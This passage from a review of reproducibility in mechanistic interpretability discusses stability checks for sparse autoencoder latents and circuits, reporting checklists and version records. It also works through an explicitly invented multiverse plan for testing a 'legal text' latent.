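Mahale's nodes were heads and MLPs, so his flip rate is not an estimate for findings about latents. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits built from latents are equally non-unique. They suggest that such circuits might remove some ambiguity, because one head can serve several purposes while a latent ideally represents a single feature.

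Circuits built from dictionary latents also involve more choices. An analyst has to choose the dictionary's width, sparsity and seed in addition to an ablation, a corrupted text, a metric and a threshold. The results would be harder to compare, too. Every circuit of heads in GPT-2 small draws on the same 144 heads, but a researcher using two dictionaries would have to match their latents before counting shared edges.

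Testing a claim about one latent requires fewer decisions. Researchers can check whether removing latent 1414 lowers the probability of legal words without ranking thousands of edges or deciding how many to keep, the steps that produced circuits of such different sizes. They still have to choose a replacement value, and Miller and colleagues' results are directly relevant to that choice.

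## What should a study test and report?

A researcher testing one legal latent has fewer decisions to make than one mapping a whole circuit, but she still has to decide which choices to vary, how much agreement to require and what to record. Since 2025, several groups have proposed rules for these decisions. Each rule covers a different stage of the work, so a study can follow one and still have a problem that following another would reveal.

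### What each proposal would catch

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to catch unreliable label scores before anyone interprets them. The researcher repeats the scoring several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw of test passages. A score passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. All four scores in their study fail, because no ICC for the draw exceeded 0.35. The overlap threshold is too lenient for choosing individual latents, since detection on Pythia met it even though its top-ten lists barely overlapped.

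Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five fields: the corpus, the method of selecting firing passages, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. It leaves out the judge, which the team never varied. It also doesn't specify which factor the stability measure must cover, so a paper could report that its scores are stable when the labels are reworded and omit that they change when different passages are drawn. Adding the judge and requiring a measure of stability across draws would fix both problems.

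For dictionary training, Song and colleagues want developers to report PW-MCC whenever they propose an architecture, compare designs or release dictionaries for others to use. In their experience, two or three runs give a stable average, and matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary processor. Someone who needs a dictionary for a single study may do better to spend the money on longer training rather than extra runs, but should then list the missing check as a limitation. They warn that consistency scores could favour common patterns over rare but important ones, such as features of low-resource languages.

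Reconstruction can stabilize long before the latents do. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore recommends reporting every consistency score with its random baseline, along with reconstruction, agreement between firing patterns on new text, and a test of what the latents do.

Mahale proposes a rule for the final conclusion. The researcher chooses a tolerance α in advance and accepts the conclusion only if

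modal share ≥ 1 − α

One proposed rule allows a tolerance of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 for disagreement among specifications, so even the most lenient version requires 80% of them to agree. The researcher must also cite a source for every option, publish the code that turns results into conclusions, and report how many specifications each option lost. Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis choice is correct.

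The lost specifications matter because the modal share excludes them. In Mahale's circuit study, the most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the specifications that produced a result, but only 19.6% of the 15,840 that ran. A study could pass the rule by discarding most of the specifications that disagree with the most common statement. As with the flip rate, a broader conclusion also makes the rule easier to pass.

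Other problems emerge only after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a small network performs the same algebraic task. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative reviewing, in which researchers use a public platform to attach replications, negative results and objections to particular claims at any time. These researchers would also write guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates.

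Much of this information already exists but is hard to find. One example from Lan and colleagues is a forum comment by a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. Bloom's correction about ghost gradients is in an announcement that people who download his dictionaries might never read. The platform Lan and colleagues propose depends on active users, however, and they had not yet recruited any when they published the proposal.

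### A version record

Anyone who wants to repeat or audit a study also needs to know exactly what ran. In an example by Lan and colleagues, auditors record the model checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation set. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, also want authors to record the place in the network and how they normalised the dictionary's directions, because normalisation changes the scale of firing strengths. The software changes of 2025 and 2026 are a reason to add several more entries:

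| Entry | What to write down | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Library releases | Exact versions of transformers, PyTorch and the interpretability libraries | A layer output that changed type |
| Model revision | Identifier of the exact weights and tokenizer files | New files under the same model name |
| Precision | Number format of the model and of the dictionary | A new default format |
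| Attention code | Eager or SDPA | The source of small numerical differences |
| Processing flags | Weight processing, scaling, start-of-text token | A dictionary reading activations it wasn't trained on |
| Hook point | Full name, such as `blocks.4.hook_resid_pre` | Activations from the wrong layer |
| Hardware | Type of GPU, and the batch size | Differences between machines |

Hardware can affect results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests scores meant to identify interventions that produce the right answer through the wrong internal route. When the researchers reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different GPU, several of these scores changed by up to 0.21 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method includes an optimisation step that gave different results on the two machines. The researchers therefore report only averages over many configurations.

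Recording the version of a script isn't enough if the script relies on defaults. If it doesn't name a number format, for example, the format depends on the installed release of transformers. A researcher can avoid this by setting every entry in the table explicitly and having the program save the values it used. She should also save the judge's answers, because a company may withdraw the judge model. In Mahale's study, every reported number can be traced to a configuration, a seed and a description of the software environment.

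### A worked plan for the legal latent

The following plan and its results are invented. A researcher wants to test the finding that a latent tracks legal text and that removing it lowers the probability of legal words. She can't identify the latent by its index number, because latent 1414 in one dictionary is unrelated to latent 1414 in another. Instead, she writes: "In BatchTopK dictionaries for this layer, the latent that best separates legal text from other formal text also does so on new passages, and removing it lowers the probability of legal words."

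| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50, 100, 200 | 3 |
| Width | 16,384 or 65,536 latents | 2 |
| Training seed | Three different seeds | 3 |
| Test corpus | Court opinions or contracts, each mixed with other formal text | 2 |
| Explainer | Two models from different companies | 2 |
| Loader | TransformerLens' older loader with processing off, or its newer bridge | 2 |

The first three choices require 3 · 2 · 3 = 18 training runs. The other three multiply these to 18 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 144 specifications without further training. Before starting, she publishes the following procedure:

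1. **Matching rule.** In each dictionary, she picks the latent with the highest F1 score on 2,000 passages, half of them legal and half formal but not legal. She doesn't use these passages again. The 18 latents chosen in this way count as counterparts.
2. **Tracking test.** On new passages from the test corpus, the latent must reach an F1 of 0.8. The explainer's label must contain a word from a fixed list, such as "law" or "court". Using only the label, a judge must predict with an accuracy of at least 0.75 which of 200 passages make the latent fire.
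3. **Removal test.** She subtracts the latent's contribution and keeps the reconstruction error. A fixed list of legal words must lose at least 5% of its probability, and the loss must be larger than for at least 95 of 100 control latents with contributions of similar size.
4. **Pass mark.** A program assigns each specification one of four conclusions: both tests passed, tracking only, removal only, or neither. She accepts the claim if at least 90% of specifications pass both tests.

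She matches latents by what they respond to because matching by direction works badly across widths, where one latent may split into several. She still reports the cosines between the 18 latents, which show whether the dictionaries contain similar directions or only different latents that pass the same tests. These cosines can be interpreted using results from Song and colleagues, who had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, and 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

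The control latents show whether removing any latent of that size would have done similar damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend a null edit, in which the researcher runs the whole removal procedure but leaves every firing strength unchanged. If the researcher keeps the error, the model's output should stay the same, so any change reveals a mistake in the code.

The pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge the same about the thresholds in their own evaluation framework. Fixing the pass marks in advance at least prevents the researcher from moving them to get the result she wants. She can also report how many specifications would have passed if the marks were slightly higher or lower.

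The two loaders should produce the same activations apart from rounding, so the researcher compares them to find bugs, whereas she varies the other choices to test how robust the finding is. She gives both loaders the same passages, labels and judge's answers. If a specification passes with one loader and fails with the other, she stops and looks for a bug, for example by repeating the comparison with 64-bit numbers. She might find only that rounding lowered an F1 score from 0.8001 to 0.7999, but she should check before assuming so.

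The 144 specifications give fewer than 144 independent results. Changing the explainer repeats the same result because the removal test doesn't use the label, and changing the loader should repeat it too. Each dictionary contributes eight specifications, or 5.6% of the total. If one dictionary fails all eight, up to 94.4% of the specifications can still pass, but if two do, at most 88.9% can pass and the claim fails.

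The number of training runs also limits how well a study can rule out failures, even if every run succeeds. If all n runs succeed and are a random sample of possible runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 15% for 18 runs and 63% for the three seeds at one combination of L0 and width, so three successes are only weak evidence that runs at that setting reliably succeed.

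### How to read the result

Suppose the plan could end in one of these ways:

| Outcome | Both | Tracking only | Removal only | Neither | Share passing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 138 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Stable at one width only | 84 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| Unstable | 52 | 45 | 12 | 35 | 36% |

If the result is stable, the researcher can accept the claim for the range she tested, but not for an L0 of 20 or another layer. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to computational social science, warns that robustness is not certainty. To check whether the tracking depends on anything the model learned, she could train another dictionary on a copy of the model with random weights. If that dictionary's best latent also passes the tracking test, legal vocabulary alone may explain that part of the result.

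Suppose that, in the middle row, all 72 specifications with the narrow width pass both tests, but only 12 of the 72 with the wide width do. The flip rate is 0.49 overall but 0.14 when the researcher compares only specifications of the same width, so width explains most of the disagreement. One possible reason is absorption, which is more common in wide dictionaries. She can report the removal effect for narrow dictionaries, but she noticed this pattern only after seeing the data. She could test it properly by training a few more narrow dictionaries with new seeds.

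In the unstable case, the flip rate is 0.71. The researcher should first compare dictionaries that differ only in their seed. If their results differ, retraining alone can change the conclusion, and choosing a different L0 or width may not help. In that case, she should drop the claim about a latent, but she could still use a probe to test whether the model represents legal text.

### A cheaper version for downloaded dictionaries

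Many researchers can't train 18 dictionaries, but they can download one, such as Bloom's, and still test eight specifications by combining the two corpora, two explainers and two loaders. They should first compare the dictionary's L0 and reconstruction error with the published values to catch a wrong loading option. A 90% pass mark requires all eight specifications to agree, because seven out of eight is only 87.5%.

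A researcher who tested only one seed has to make a narrower claim, such as "Latent 1414 in this release tracks legal text, and removing it lowers the probability of legal words." The claim should include the index number because it is about one particular latent. She should also state that she didn't test other seeds.

If a collection offers three L0 levels and two widths for the same layer, a researcher can test six dictionaries and get 48 specifications. This tests the training settings well but may reveal little about the effect of the random seed. The Gemma Scope dictionaries, for instance, all started from the same seed.

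### Cost, and checklists without thought

Barez and colleagues include stability among five dimensions of a finding that researchers should evaluate. The others are whether importance scores match measured effects, how much of the behaviour the finding explains, whether the identified parts are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. They concede that testing all five could take too many resources for large studies. Mahale says his measurement takes few resources compared with the sweep of discovery runs, but an ordinary study would not otherwise need such a sweep. His sweep took 1,320 runs on a very small model.

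A study can use much less compute by running only some of the combinations. In the legal example, the researcher could train one dictionary for each of the six combinations of L0 and width, then repeat one combination with two more seeds. That takes eight training runs instead of 18. She couldn't tell whether the seed matters more at some settings than at others, but she could still detect a large effect of width, L0 or seed. Since scoring takes much less compute than training, she should cut draws and test passages last.

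Authors may also fill in checklists mechanically. Lan and colleagues warn of a false sense of rigour and illustrate it with an invented audit. A study claims to have found the parts of a model that recognise signs of a heart attack in patient descriptions. The auditors collect all the files, check the prompts and reproduce the main plots with new seeds. The study would pass a checklist that covered only files, seeds and reproduction, but the auditors then notice that it measured only the probability of the "urgent" label. When they compare the logits of "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect.

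Lan and colleagues therefore want guidelines to be minimal, open to revision and backed by evidence. They reject the objection that interpretability is too young or changes too fast for standards, arguing that general approaches such as replacing activations are likely to outlast particular tools. Their argument is plausible for broad rules, such as testing more than one seed, but less convincing for detailed ones, given how quickly the recommended dictionary architecture has changed.

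### Should researchers standardise their choices or vary them?

A difference in scores may come from the scoring procedure, as van der Ben and colleagues found. If every study used the same corpus, judge and number of draws, readers could compare scores from different papers, but every result would then depend on those choices. For example, if everyone tested latents only on the Pile, researchers would not learn which labels fail on contracts.

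A standard can also spread an error. All three major brain-imaging packages shared the assumptions that produced too many false positives, so requiring everyone to use one of them would have made the error look like agreement between studies. Interpretability could have a similar problem. The SCR and TPP scores are part of a widely used test suite, but Chanin found that both can fall as a dictionary improves.

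Even choosing what to standardise is difficult. Of the seven choices in Mahale's data, the evaluation metric had the largest effect on the final statements, but it accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size, so someone who looked only at the circuits would probably ignore it.

Reporting variation avoids giving one arbitrary choice special status, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm readers and hide a real effect. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. For scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, this gives 0.10/0.75 = 0.13. Adding a fourth setting can widen the range but never narrow it, so a study that tests fewer settings tends to look more stable. Readers therefore need to see the list of settings along with the number.

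Researchers should standardise choices that have a right answer, such as giving a dictionary the activations it was trained on, and choices they must hold constant to compare two dictionaries fairly. They should vary the choices that competent researchers make differently and that the claim is not supposed to depend on. The legal plan fixes the judge and pass marks and varies L0, width and seed. A shared benchmark could do both by prescribing a common set of corpora and draws and reporting the spread as well as the average.

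### Signs of uptake

Some researchers have started to build on these proposals. Mahale presents his acceptance rule as an answer to Lan and colleagues' call for auditing standards. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing dictionaries across seeds and reporting fragile findings alongside robust ones. The survey is not fully independent support, because Barez, Lan and Oozeer co-wrote both it and the call for auditing standards.

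The NeurIPS checklist, reprinted in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), doesn't require authors to release code, but they must offer some reasonable way to reproduce their results. A paper could meet this general requirement with one dictionary and one seed. The ACL conference published both Song and colleagues' and Lan and colleagues' papers in 2026, but publishing a proposal doesn't commit a conference to enforcing it.

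Software can make some checks routine. For example, nnterp tests each model when it loads. Lan and colleagues also mention efforts to check published work. Second Look Research aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, and public leaderboards compare methods on shared tasks.

Evidence on what papers currently report is limited. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list the assumptions behind causal claims and test at least one. They examined ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Seven of the ten had neither a test that could have shown the claim to be wrong nor a sensitivity analysis. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from titles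 and abstracts, which would rarely show whether a paper had one. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, and they did not count how many reported seeds or software versions.
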